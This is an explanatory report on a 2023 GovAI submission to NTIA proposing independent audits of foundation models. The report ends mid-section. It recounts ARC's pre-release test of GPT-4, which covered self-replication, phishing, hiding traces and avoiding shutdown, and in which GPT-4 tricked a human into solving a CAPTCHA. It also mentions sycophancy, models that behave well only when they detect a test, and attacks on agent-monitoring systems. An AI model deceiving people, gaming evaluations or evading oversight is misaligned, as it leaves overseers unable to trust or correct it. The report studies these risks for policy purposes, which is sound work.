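# The 2023 response by GovAI researchers to NTIA on AI accountability

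## What did NTIA ask, and who wrote the GovAI response?

*Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* is a 14-page paper that Thornton, Schuett and two colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, sent to the US government on 12 June 2023. They wanted the government to require developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, to undergo independent audits before and after release. Risk assessment would begin before training and continue for as long as the model was in use, and the government could stop a model that was harmful enough. They did not propose requiring developers to have a licence.

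### An agency that advises

GovAI researchers sent the paper to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a part of the Commerce Department that deals mostly with radio spectrum and broadband grants. Under the statute in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, NTIA is the President's principal adviser on telecommunications policy. It has some binding powers, such as assigning radio frequencies to federal agencies and revoking those assignments. Its listed function closest to AI is studying and making recommendations on the convergence of computer and communications technology, and none of its listed functions lets it order a private company to test a model.

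Zhu (2022), in *The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, shows how NTIA differs from a regulator such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC makes and enforces rules for communications by wire and radio and investigates breaches, while NTIA presents the executive branch's views to the FCC and Congress. NTIA's head at the time, Alan Davidson, described the job as thinking about "what the law ought to say" as well as what it does say (Davidson (2023), in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson AI Accountability*).

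Congress, another agency, or a company acting voluntarily would have to act on whatever NTIA concluded. When the final report came out in March 2024, Serena Oduro of the advocacy group Data & Society thought it might influence how agencies carried out President Biden's executive order on AI, and perhaps how companies behaved, according to Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024). The GovAI researchers seem to have written with NTIA's reliance on others in mind, since they addressed their recommendations to "government" at large and named no agency to enforce them.

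### The request for comment

A US agency issues a request for comment to put questions to the public before it forms a policy. Davidson announced this one at the University of Pittsburgh on 11 April 2023. Two days later, NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, under docket NTIA-2023-0005. Comments were due by 12 June, and the GovAI researchers submitted theirs that day.

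NTIA asked 34 questions, and respondents did not have to answer all of them. It took its definition of an AI system from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body. That definition covers almost any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions, including résumé filters and chatbots. Davidson's examples of harm were mortgage algorithms that turned down more applicants from communities of color, hiring tools that broke disability law, and deepfakes. NTIA wanted to know how outsiders could get reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, safe and effective. It called supplying that evidence "assurance".

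Davidson's model for this was the financial audit. An investor cannot go through a company's books, so an independent accountant checks them against shared rules and the investor relies on the result. Davidson added that finance had needed policy to make this work and that AI might need it too. NTIA's launch text, reproduced in CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment*, also compares AI to food and cars, which do not reach the market without some assurance of safety. The two comparisons suggest different institutions, because accountants audit a running business every year, whereas a car's safety is checked before anyone can buy it. The GovAI researchers asked for both kinds of check.

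NTIA's staff made only limited use of the accounting analogy. In the request, they placed finance, with its fairly uniform practices, at one end of a range and environmental and social reporting, where standards vary widely, at the other. They expected AI accountability to be a mixture for some time. They also warned that an audit with too narrow a scope could create a "false sense" of assurance, and that there might be too little access to the system, too few qualified people, and no adequate standard to audit against. The GovAI researchers list the same three obstacles.

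NTIA asked about audits throughout its questionnaire, including what internal and external audits are each good for, when in a system's life they should happen, what hinders independent audits, and who should pay. In one sub-question, it asked whether accountability practices can have any real effect without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. In question 18, it asked whether AI systems, especially riskier ones, should be released with quality assurance certificates.

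None of NTIA's 34 questions contains the word "licensing", although question 30 invited views on mandatory measures and on a possible federal AI law. Yet in the overview of its final report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), NTIA wrote that it had asked about "regulatory requirements such as audits or licensing". The agency was probably using the word loosely, since the same overview has the phrase "pre-release certification (or licensing)". But a company can sell an uncertified product unless a law forbids it, whereas a company that needs a licence must wait until it has one. NTIA did not explicitly ask about licensing, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the GovAI researchers' silence on it.

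### Who else answered

NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments four days after the deadline. The final report gives the total as "over 1,440" unique comments, and an NTIA employee read them all. About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organisations or people writing for them. Of this second group, 48% came from industry and its trade associations, 37% from advocacy groups, and 15% from academic and other research organisations.

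Imbue, an AI company that had also submitted a comment, published a separate count in *Where are the good policy ideas?* with similar results: 83 comments from corporations and industry groups, 76 from nonprofits, and 27 from academic groups. The two counts differ on nonprofits, probably because some commenters were classified differently. In both counts, about one comment in fifty came from research groups.

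The individuals who commented had other concerns, with copyright and loss of income far ahead of the rest. For *The need for trust*, Imbue had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about some 1,200 individual comments and checked its answers against those of human readers. Three quarters of the commenters called for regulation, though only 9% described a harm they had suffered themselves. Some 21% said they were artists, compared with 1.6% of the US workforce, so the comments are not a representative sample of public opinion, and Imbue does not present them as one. Still, the commenters' concerns differed sharply from those in the GovAI paper, which includes neither lost jobs nor artists' copyright in its list of harms.

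### GovAI and the four authors

GovAI began in 2018 inside the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford and became an independent organisation in 2021. It researches how societies should handle advanced AI. The response has four authors. Everett Thornton, listed first, was a Summer Research Fellow at GovAI. Jonas Schuett and Lennart Heim were Research Fellows, and Markus Anderljung was Head of Policy.

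NTIA had already cited one of Schuett's papers in a footnote to its question about generative AI. The paper, co-written with Jakob Mökander and others, is about auditing large language models. Schuett was also the lead author of the expert survey behind the submission's figures on support for audits.

GovAI's website states, above the summary of *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, that the views are the authors' and do not represent the organisation's. "GovAI's comment" is therefore shorthand for a comment by four people who worked there. The paper is easy to mistake for an institutional statement because it opens with a profile of GovAI and a list of its researchers' publications, and because one of the four ran GovAI's policy work. Given the disclaimer, it would be wrong to cite the nine recommendations as GovAI's positions or to assume that all of the authors' colleagues agreed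 with them.

### The terms

A foundation model is a large model that has had a first round of general training on broad data and that people can use to build many different applications. GPT-4 is one example. Microsoft and many smaller firms built it into products. Thornton and colleagues also name Claude and two image generators, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2. NTIA later used nearly the same definition, and both groups trace it to a 2021 paper by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues.

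A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the limit of current capability. In June 2023, GPT-4 was a frontier model, but BERT, an older language model that NTIA gives as an example of a foundation model, was well below that limit. The distinction affects the proposals because the authors mention "frontier AI developers" only when they ask for better information-sharing with government, while their audit requirement covers developers of foundation models in general. Taken literally, the requirement would include a university group with a modest foundation model. The authors probably did not intend this, since elsewhere in the paper they want regulators to be stricter with large, capable systems than with small academic ones, but they did not set a threshold for the audit requirement.

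"Audit" and "assessment" are harder to define. NTIA wrote that, in common usage, an assessment is often an organisation's internal review of its own system to identify risks, and an audit is often an external review against accepted benchmarks. By this usage, a developer that considers who might misuse its chatbot before launching it is doing an assessment, while the bias checks that New York City requires for certain automated hiring tools are audits. But NTIA acknowledged that the terms had no standard definitions and that insiders or outsiders might do either. The GovAI researchers write of "audits and assessments" without distinguishing them. They also mention internal audits, so "audit" alone does not necessarily mean an external review. When they mean an external one, they write "external", "independent" or "third-party".

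NTIA later reserved "audit" for independent evaluations in its *Glossary of Terms* (2024), citing the same paper by Mökander, Schuett and others in support. The wider field did not follow. As late as January 2025, the Center for Democracy & Technology complained in *Assessing AI* (2025) that people often used "auditing", "impact assessment" and "evaluation" interchangeably.

Licensing means that a developer must have government permission before it trains or releases certain models. Radio, which is close to NTIA's own work, is an example. As Zhu explains, anyone outside the federal government who wants to transmit on an allocated frequency generally has to get a licence from the FCC first. The GovAI researchers did ask for a power to stop harmful models, but under that power a developer may go ahead until someone intervenes.

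### Why only foundation models

NTIA had asked about AI in general, but Thornton and colleagues focused on foundation models. They said in a footnote that audits of narrower systems are also important and that many of their recommendations would apply to those systems too. They chose the narrower scope mostly because foundation models affect so many people. Hundreds of millions were already using models such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, and companies were building them into office software and other products, possibly in time including critical infrastructure. A fault in a foundation model turns up in every product built on it, so it can affect far more people than a fault in one hiring tool, which hurts the people who apply through it.

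They therefore disagreed with the European Union's draft AI Act, under which, as they read it, a system's level of risk depended only on what people used it for. They thought regulators should also consider how many people a system affects, what it can do, and how well it is aligned, which roughly means how far it acts as its user or developer intends.

The effects of an AI system depend on where it is deployed, and an auditor who examines only the underlying model cannot see that. NTIA had raised this difficulty in its questions, and the GovAI researchers partly concede it. They write that the range of possible applications makes it extremely difficult to assess all the risks, and they want auditors to look at wider social effects too. An audit of the model can catch a fault before many products inherit it, but it cannot replace a check on a product built on the model, such as a hiring tool.

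The harms the GovAI researchers listed as already present were discrimination, stereotyping, toxic language, false or misleading information, influence campaigns and cyberattacks. They did not estimate how common any of these was, and for most they cited earlier surveys of the risks. The only individual case they described was that of a Belgian man who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot that had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The case is grave, but the sequence of events does not by itself establish what caused his death.

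The researchers were more tentative about the future. As developers scale models up, unplanned and unpredicted abilities can appear, and some of these may be dangerous. The researchers gave the example of GPT-4, which, with prompting, had tricked humans into solving a CAPTCHA for it, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep machines out. Finding security flaws in software, manipulating people and designing biological weapons were still only possibilities in mid-2023. The researchers thought such abilities could do damage in two ways. People could misuse them for disinformation, hacking or terrorism, and developers might be unable to prevent this because they cannot reliably control what a model does. A poorly aligned system could also cause harm without a malicious user.

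The authors relied on two sources for the CAPTCHA story: OpenAI's own technical report and the Alignment Research Center, an outside group that had tested GPT-4 before its release. Both sources depended on OpenAI's willingness to publish or to give outsiders access. This is weak support for a forecast about models in general, but it is consistent with the authors' complaint that policymakers knew too little about these systems and that the companies did not know much more.

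## What kind of outside audits did the authors propose?

Thornton and colleagues wanted outsiders to examine both foundation models and the companies that build them. They thought developers should also audit themselves, but did not trust internal audits alone.

### The case for outsiders

The authors' argument for outside audits starts from companies' interests, which they write "are not always aligned with the public interest". A developer earns money by releasing a model, while other people suffer much of the harm if criminals use it for fraud. According to *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), internal audits can fail because auditors may collude with the colleagues they are checking, and managers may ignore findings that threaten the business.

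CGO's *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, which several state think tanks co-signed, urged policymakers to identify market failures before acting. Harm to bystanders is a standard example of a market failure, but Thornton and colleagues did not try to measure it. They doubted that lawsuits would correct it because legal standing may be difficult to establish for many possible harms.

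Developers may also lack the staff and the range of expertise to assess everything a general-purpose model can do. For example, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company hired outside cybersecurity experts, who found that GPT-4 could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them. A developer can fill gaps in its expertise by hiring outsiders itself, as OpenAI did, so only the argument from incentives is a reason to make those outsiders independent.

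The last premise is that policymakers cannot govern AI models without knowing what the models can do, how controllable they are, and how companies manage the risks. An audit could supply this information and also give others an early warning. A firm that learned of a model's hacking ability, for example, could use the model to find and fix its own security weaknesses. Others benefit only if the findings leave the audited company, so it matters a great deal who controls publication.

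The authors admitted that such audits would be hard. Only a few people and organisations could audit the most advanced models. Researchers often got access only after release, and then only through an API, which let them send a model inputs and receive its outputs. There were no settled criteria, or even reliable tests for whether a model had a given property. The authors' nine recommendations included government support for standards and better access, but none was to train or fund auditors.

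### What an auditor would look for

Existing guidelines already called for AI systems to be fair, robust, explainable and accurate. Thornton and colleagues added three criteria for foundation models:

- **Dangerous capabilities:** whether the model can, for instance, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people.
- **Alignment:** how well aligned the model is, including how well the developer's guardrails limit harmful behaviour.
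- **Truthfulness:** how prone the model is to state falsehoods or to misrepresent its reasoning or how much it knows.

A model that can write an attack program but reliably refuses to has a dangerous capability and effective guardrails. An auditor needs to measure the two separately, because someone who steals the model could remove the guardrails and keep the capability.

Thornton and colleagues also wanted "robustness" to cover specification failures, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its developer intended. Their example was sycophancy, where the developer wants true and helpful answers but the model learns to give answers people like, even when it could give better ones. NIST defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its performance in varied circumstances, so a chatbot that flatters every user in every setting could count as robust. The broader definition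 overlaps with their alignment criterion and stretches an engineering term, but an auditor working from NIST's framework would then have to look for such failures under an existing heading.

They proposed three methods for testing models. One of these, benchmarking, means running a model on a fixed set of tasks and scoring the results. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Mökander and colleagues discuss, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas and produces a percentage score for truthfulness. They warn that a high score does not guarantee truthful answers in a specialised field. Benchmarks are also less useful if the questions were in the model's training data. OpenAI found that GPT-4's training data included 39% of the questions on a law school admission test it had given the model, although the model's score rose from 163 to 169 when those questions were excluded.

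Auditors would try to make the model do something harmful, which is called elicitation, when no good benchmark exists. If they do not know what harm to look for, they would need exploratory research, such as interpretability work, which studies a model's internal workings.

### The GPT-4 replication test

The authors illustrated elicitation with a test by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let ARC examine whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC broke this question into smaller tasks, including running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server, hiding traces of its activity, and hiring people online for small jobs. The CAPTCHA deception came from this last task. Overall, ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself,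 acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

OpenAI disclosed two important limits on the test. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the tasks), as a determined misuser might if they had the chance. ARC also never had access to the version that OpenAI released. That version could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems, and weaknesses in these two areas had been among the factors holding the earlier versions back.

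In a later paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), the testers found that the agents they built from language models could complete only the easiest of their tasks. They warned that these results put no upper limit on the risk.

When an auditor elicits a harmful behaviour, this shows that the model can produce it under those conditions. A failed attempt shows only that these auditors did not elicit it with the tools, time and model version they had. Thornton and colleagues wrote that such a failure gives "some evidence" of safety without proving it, which seems right. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the auditors tried and how much access they had, so an audit report that omits these details is of little use.

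Scores can mislead too. OpenAI ran similar replication tasks on a later model for its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), and the model scored 0% in 100 trials. A few attempts had passed the automatic grader, but people who checked them found that the model had not completed the task. In one case it had started the right kind of web server without connecting it to a language model as the task required. These results are for old models and don't show what current agents can do, but a score is still hard to interpret without the underlying record.

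### Who chooses the auditor?

Thornton and colleagues proposed that a company and a third party decide together whether an audit happens, who conducts it, what it covers, what the auditor may see, and what becomes public. They did not specify whether the third party would be a regulator, a professional body or something else.

Thornton and colleagues relied here on *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which reviews audit systems in fields from nursing homes to finance. Its strongest evidence is about payment. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when their fees came from a central fund than when the audited firm paid them. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Raji and colleagues conclude that, ideally, the audited company should neither select nor directly pay its auditor. NTIA had asked who should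 pay for AI audits, but Thornton and colleagues did not answer.

Their sources also partly disagree about how closely auditors should work with developers. Mökander and colleagues think audits work best when the two cooperate, because the developer has much of the necessary knowledge. Raji and colleagues are wary of this, and criticise an audit of Pymetrics, a maker of hiring software, in which the company helped frame the questions. Putting a third party between company and auditor is a sensible compromise if the third party can overrule the company, but the authors did not explicitly give it that power.

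As for what to audit, they wanted government to require model audits and governance audits of foundation model developers. The division comes from Mökander and colleagues, whose scheme has three layers:

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, responsibilities and risk management | Staff, documents, and details of how and why the model was built |
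| Model | The model's capabilities and limitations before anyone adapts it for a product | The model itself and its training data |
| Application | A product's legality and its effects on users | Often only the product's inputs and outputs, or public information |

Auditors at each layer should use findings from the others. For example, if a model audit found that a model often invented medical facts, the auditor of a health chatbot built on it would check whether the chatbot's makers had addressed the problem. Mökander and colleagues wanted every developer of a large language model to undergo governance and model audits, with application audits used more selectively. Thornton and colleagues adopted the two mandatory layers. They wrote that auditors should often examine wider social effects too, but did not require this.

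### Checking auditors against each other

To keep independent audits from becoming "box-ticking exercises", the authors suggested having several auditors evaluate the same company separately and then comparing their findings. They called these "adversarial audits" and pointed to France, where listed companies must have two financial auditors.

The French system differs from what the GovAI researchers described because the two firms do not each carry out a full audit. According to *Joint Audit in France* (2022), by the French audit regulator H3C, the firms divide the work, review each other's share, and sign a joint report that discloses any disagreement. H3C presumes that a 60–40 split of hours and fees is balanced and that anything beyond 70–30 is unbalanced.

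Even this limited duplication raises costs. H3C cites estimates of 10% to 30% and considers the increase a fair price for better audits. In *Joint Audit*, the International Federation of Accountants found costs 10% to 28% higher for large French companies than for British ones.

Research has not found the better quality that H3C expects. *Are joint audits associated with higher audit fees?* (André and colleagues, 2016) compared listed companies in France, Britain and Italy. Fees were higher in France, but abnormal accruals, which are unusual accounting adjustments that can be a sign of manipulated profits, did not differ significantly. *Consequences of the abandonment of mandatory joint audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017) studied companies in Denmark before and after the country abandoned compulsory joint audits in 2005. It also found that joint audits cost more, with no significant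 link to quality.

*Mandatory Joint Audit and Audit Quality* (Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues, 2021) examined large companies in 16 European countries and found a similar result on accruals. French companies may even have done worse by another measure, since they were more likely to narrowly beat an earnings target. All of these measures are indirect. H3C can point to cases, such as Vivendi Universal, where having two auditors helped uncover problems.

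The French precedent is therefore weak support for the proposal. The best argument for several AI auditors is instead that elicitation depends on ingenuity, so a second team may think of an attack that the first one missed. But separate full audits would probably cost more than the French arrangement and need more of the experts the authors thought scarce.

### Access and records

Companies have good reasons to restrict access to their models, since anyone with a full copy could sell it or remove its guardrails. The GovAI researchers therefore proposed structured transparency, which lets outsiders learn particular facts without seeing everything else. For example, an auditor might run an approved query on private training data and receive only the result.

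The GovAI researchers' main practical proposal was a secure research API that would give users different levels of access depending on how much the operator trusted them. Some researchers and auditors could fine-tune a model, compare its versions, and inspect its architecture and training data. Either the companies or a third party could run the API, and an external review board would help prevent leaks of trade secrets. The researchers wanted to connect it to the National AI Research Resource, a planned US programme to give researchers computing power and data.

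Such an interface would have let ARC fine-tune GPT-4. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP 2023) independently asked for something similar, an "inspectability API" for certified researchers. The timing of access also matters. If OpenAI had opened a research API only on launch day, ARC still could not have warned anyone beforehand.

Auditors also need a paper trail. The authors wanted developers to keep:

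- all their audits and assessments;
- the computing power they use each quarter or year, broken down by purpose, with the size of the models they trained and which ones they deployed;
- datasheets, which document how a company uses data;
- a log of cybersecurity incidents, to help prevent the theft or leakage of powerful models.

The most distinctive item is computing power, a key input to AI development that is easy to count, unlike a model's alignment. An auditor could compare records of a company's computing use with the models it has disclosed and ask about any large gap. However, the authors called these "internal records" and did not explain when outsiders could see them. They also did not answer NTIA's question about how long developers should keep them.

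### Are audits premature, or falsely reassuring?

It may be too early to make AI audits compulsory without agreed rules like those in accounting. CITP's researchers came close to this objection, though they did not oppose audits. They observed that people in the field used words such as "audit" with little agreement on what the work involves, and they wanted a standard-setting body to decide what an AI audit is for and what it should measure. Mökander, one of the signatories, had been working on this problem.

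Thornton and colleagues conceded that the criteria for audits were missing. They wanted government to support standard-setting immediately and to require audits "soon", and they expected early audits to help develop the science that standards depend on. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which need a fixed standard, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. ARC's finding that GPT-4 could deceive a worker, for example, did not depend on a fixed standard.

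This is a good answer if audits are meant to find faults. It is less convincing if they are meant to decide whether a company may release a model, because someone must then decide how much danger is too much. Without that threshold, two competent auditors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to allow the release.

The other worry is that a poor audit may be worse than none. Data & Society, a research institute, warned in its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023) that even formally independent auditors can come to depend on a good reputation with industry and soften their judgments. It also thought that purely technical audits would miss harms that only the people affected can describe, and feared a "mirage of accountability". Raji and colleagues give an example of how companies can misuse a sound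 test. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's method, which did not address how Clearview got its photographs of faces.

The GovAI researchers proposed independent selection of auditors, rival auditors and outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), all of which would make a whitewash harder. But they didn't address how auditors would be paid, which is a large gap. Data & Society wanted broad public access to audit results, while the GovAI researchers would have allowed reporting to government or a third party instead, because some findings could help attackers. That caution is reasonable for the details of a weapons test, but it is a poor reason to withhold an audit's scope, the auditor's access or the main conclusion, because readers need these to tell a serious audit from a superficial one.

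### Outside testing in 2025 and 2026

Outside examination of frontier models has become more common, and some of it goes beyond testing the model. METR published reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports in October 2025 and March 2026, the later one on Claude Opus 4.6. It also reviewed OpenAI's methodology for gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. These reviews are close to the governance audit that Thornton and colleagues had in mind, because they examined a company's reasoning and safeguards as well as its product.

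Government institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, also test models for dangerous capabilities such as help with cyberattacks. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, so the testers depended on the companies' continued cooperation.

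Companies can also have a say in what is published. When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. This disclosure helps readers judge the report, but Thornton and colleagues wanted to remove this kind of control from developers.

The Next Web reported in "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026) that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Under that wording, a developer could decide for itself whether any outside test takes place.

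## What would developers have to do before release, and could government stop them?

The GovAI researchers proposed requiring developers to commission outside audits before and after release. Developers would not need a licence, but the government could stop a release.

### The nine recommendations

Thornton and colleagues sorted their recommendations by urgency. Government should do five things "immediately":

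- support standard-setting for foundation models, for example by working out how NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework applies to them;
- support a secure research API and connect it to the National AI Research Resource;
- fund research and development of structured transparency tools;
- ensure that auditors are highly independent wherever rules require an audit;
- build regulatory capacity through norms, protections or requirements for sharing information, aimed at frontier developers.

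It should do four more "soon":

- require developers of foundation models to have third parties audit their models and their governance, before and after deployment;
- make sure that developers take proper account of risk assessments and behavioural tests when they decide whether and how to release a model;
- be able to block the release of a "sufficiently harmful" model, or halt its training;
- require minimum cybersecurity standards, so that powerful models are harder to steal or leak.

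The response gives no dates and does not explain the order, but the reason for it is fairly clear. A developer cannot comply with an audit requirement if auditors lack access to the model and nobody has agreed what to measure. Most of the first group would address these gaps, and the second would then compel developers to act.

Cybersecurity fits this order least well, and there was a good case for moving it up. General security standards already existed in 2023, although they needed adapting to AI companies. Once someone has stolen a model, the developer's audits and deployment decisions no longer control how the thief uses it.

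### One model, from planning to release

Much of the response's scheme for assessing a model throughout its life, including a diagram of the workflow, comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023). Anderljung co-authored that paper with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities.

Suppose a company plans a language model much larger than its last one. Before training starts, its staff test the previous model and some small experimental ones, and try to predict what the new model will be able to do. They find that the previous model can already spot simple security flaws in software. The company might then remove examples of attack code from the training data, train a smaller model, or postpone the training run. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted developers to test the new model at regular intervals during training, and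 to pause if the results were worrying enough. They acknowledged that some abilities appear only at larger scale, so tests on smaller models would not reveal them.

After training, auditors can examine the model itself. Suppose they find that it can write working attack code and that its guardrails stop casual requests but not a patient attacker. The company can strengthen the guardrails, restrict who may use the model, or hold it back. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that regulators could set a minimum period for this testing, including a minimum for outside testers.

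The submission did not specify which findings should lead to which decisions. A month later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, offered an example:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Severe risk is extremely unlikely | Release without extra frontier-model restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Release with close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who may receive the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) |
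| Some uses are severely risky, others safe | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably control | Do not release; secure the model and consider deleting it |

The imaginary model probably belongs in the third row. If nobody could make its guardrails hold, it would belong in the fourth.

After release, users might connect the model to software that lets it work through long tasks by itself. The model could then carry out an attack that it could previously only describe. Thornton and colleagues wanted a jump in capability like this to trigger new audits and a fresh decision about whether and how to keep the model available. Such jumps can come late, as with GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could make it perform much better.

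The GovAI researchers called the pre-deployment stage the most important. By then, testers no longer have to guess what the model will be able to do, and the company still has time to fix the model or to delay or cancel its release. After release, the harm may already have happened, and if the company has let people download the model, it cannot recall the copies.

This reasoning is persuasive when most of the danger begins with public release, but less so when a company uses a powerful model internally for months or someone steals it before launch. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that internal use, such as having a model write code for AI researchers, could also require prior evaluation. The submission does not mention internal use.

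A developer might also train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested keeping some tests secret. They warned that a model able to recognise a test might behave well only during it, so auditors should not rely on the model's behaviour alone.

### A power to stop is not a licence

The submission contains no proposal for licensing. The researchers' closest proposal was the power to prevent deployment or pause training, which took up one line in their list. They did not define "sufficiently harmful", or say what evidence officials would need or whether a developer could appeal.

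Suppose the imaginary company wants to release its model on Monday. If it needs a licence, it must apply, show that the model meets the conditions, and wait if the regulator has not answered by Monday. If the government only has the power to stop a release, the company may go ahead unless officials act first, and they would presumably have to show that the model is harmful enough to justify stopping it. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, because that doubt would delay the release under licensing but not under a stopping power.

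Under licensing, a slow or understaffed regulator would hold up harmless models as well as dangerous ones. A power to stop releases burdens far fewer developers, but it is useless if officials learn about a dangerous model too late. The GovAI researchers' proposals on audits and information-sharing would help officials find out sooner.

Compulsory audits before release would make the two systems more alike, because the company would have to wait for its auditors, but it still wouldn't need anyone's approval. The GovAI researchers wanted audit results to "inform" deployment decisions, so a company could read a damning report and still release the model. If the law required developers to send the report to a regulator and wait 30 days for objections, the system would work much like licensing.

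Others who answered NTIA did ask for licences. In May 2023, Microsoft wanted the government to license highly capable models and the data centres used to train and run them, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). The company repeated the idea in its comment to NTIA, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*. That July, Microsoft (2023) promised in a list of voluntary commitments to support a licensing regime for developing and deploying such models.

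In its comment, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, also supported licences for frontier systems. It thought licensing could reduce the pressure on companies to race ahead and cut corners. Under the kind of system it described, a company might have to improve its security before training a frontier model, and then bear the burden of proving that the finished model was safe, as a drug maker does before selling a medicine.

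OpenAI was more tentative, suggesting that future models with significant risks might need registration and licensing. Anthropic's proposals were closer to the GovAI researchers'. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic wanted developers to report large training runs to regulators, and it wanted outsiders to attack models before release.

The submission is probably associated with licensing because it shares authors with *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper with Anderljung as lead author and Schuett among the other 23. That paper presents licences as one option among several, suitable only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches seem inadequate. It also says that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

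If licensing did become necessary, the GovAI researchers leaned towards covering development as well as deployment, because a company might use a dangerous model internally, or have it stolen, without ever releasing it. They cited experimental aircraft as a precedent, since these need a special certificate in the United States before anyone may test them. The paper notes that its listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

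In May, before Thornton and three colleagues wrote to NTIA, a paper by Shevlane and colleagues had suggested that, in a mature system, a developer might need an auditor's or regulator's approval to proceed with a risky training run. The response to NTIA cited that paper many times but did not adopt this suggestion or give a reason for leaving it out.

### What the expert survey supports

The authors relied on a survey that three of them had helped to run as evidence that their proposals had wide support. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts and received 51 responses (55.4%). About half of the respondents worked at AI labs, and most of the others worked in academia or civil society. They rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) between 26 April and 8 May 2023.

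On average, 85.2% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with a given statement, and 98% agreed with several of them, including those on pre-deployment risk assessments and third-party model audits. The submission cites the 98% figure in a footnote to its recommendation that government require audits. But every statement was about what "AGI labs should" do, not what government should require. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

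| The submission: government should... | The survey: AGI labs should... | Result |
|---|---|---|
| require third-party model audits | commission third-party model audits before deployment | 98% agreed |
| require third-party governance audits | commission audits of their governance | 87% agreed |
| be able to pause training | pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | mean 1.6 |
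| require minimum cybersecurity standards | comply with information security standards | 79% agreed |

Someone can think that every lab should pay for an audit and still oppose a law requiring it. Among the statements that involved government, reporting accidents and near misses to state bodies and other labs had a mean score of 1.7, compared with 1.1 for registering large training runs with a state body and 0.9 for notifying a state body before deployment. Lab employees gave notification before deployment a mean score of 0.5 and academics gave it 1.5, but with so few respondents the difference was not statistically significant.

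The sample was small, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that it probably overrepresented experts they already knew. They also suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. "Third-party model audits" can mean a week of testing through an API or six months with full access, and a respondent could support one and reject the other. However, lab employees agreed with the statements more than academics did overall (1.54 against 1.16), so support did not come only from people who would never have to comply.

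The survey is therefore good evidence that specialists considered these practices sensible, but it does little to show that they wanted the law to require them. Some probably did. At a 21-person workshop held alongside the survey, the need for enforcement was a central theme, and participants mentioned binding regulation as one way to put pressure on labs. Schuett and colleagues suggested that lawmakers could use the findings to choose provisions for a law, which is reasonable if lawmakers have already decided to pass one.

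### The case against mandates

Some respondents to NTIA opposed compulsory audits on principle. In *Public Interest Comment on the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, Chilson and Rinehart (2023), two researchers at the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, argued that markets already hold software companies to account. A company with a bad product loses customers and its reputation, and companies can buy audits voluntarily to win trust. Laws on discrimination, product liability and deceptive business practices also apply to AI.

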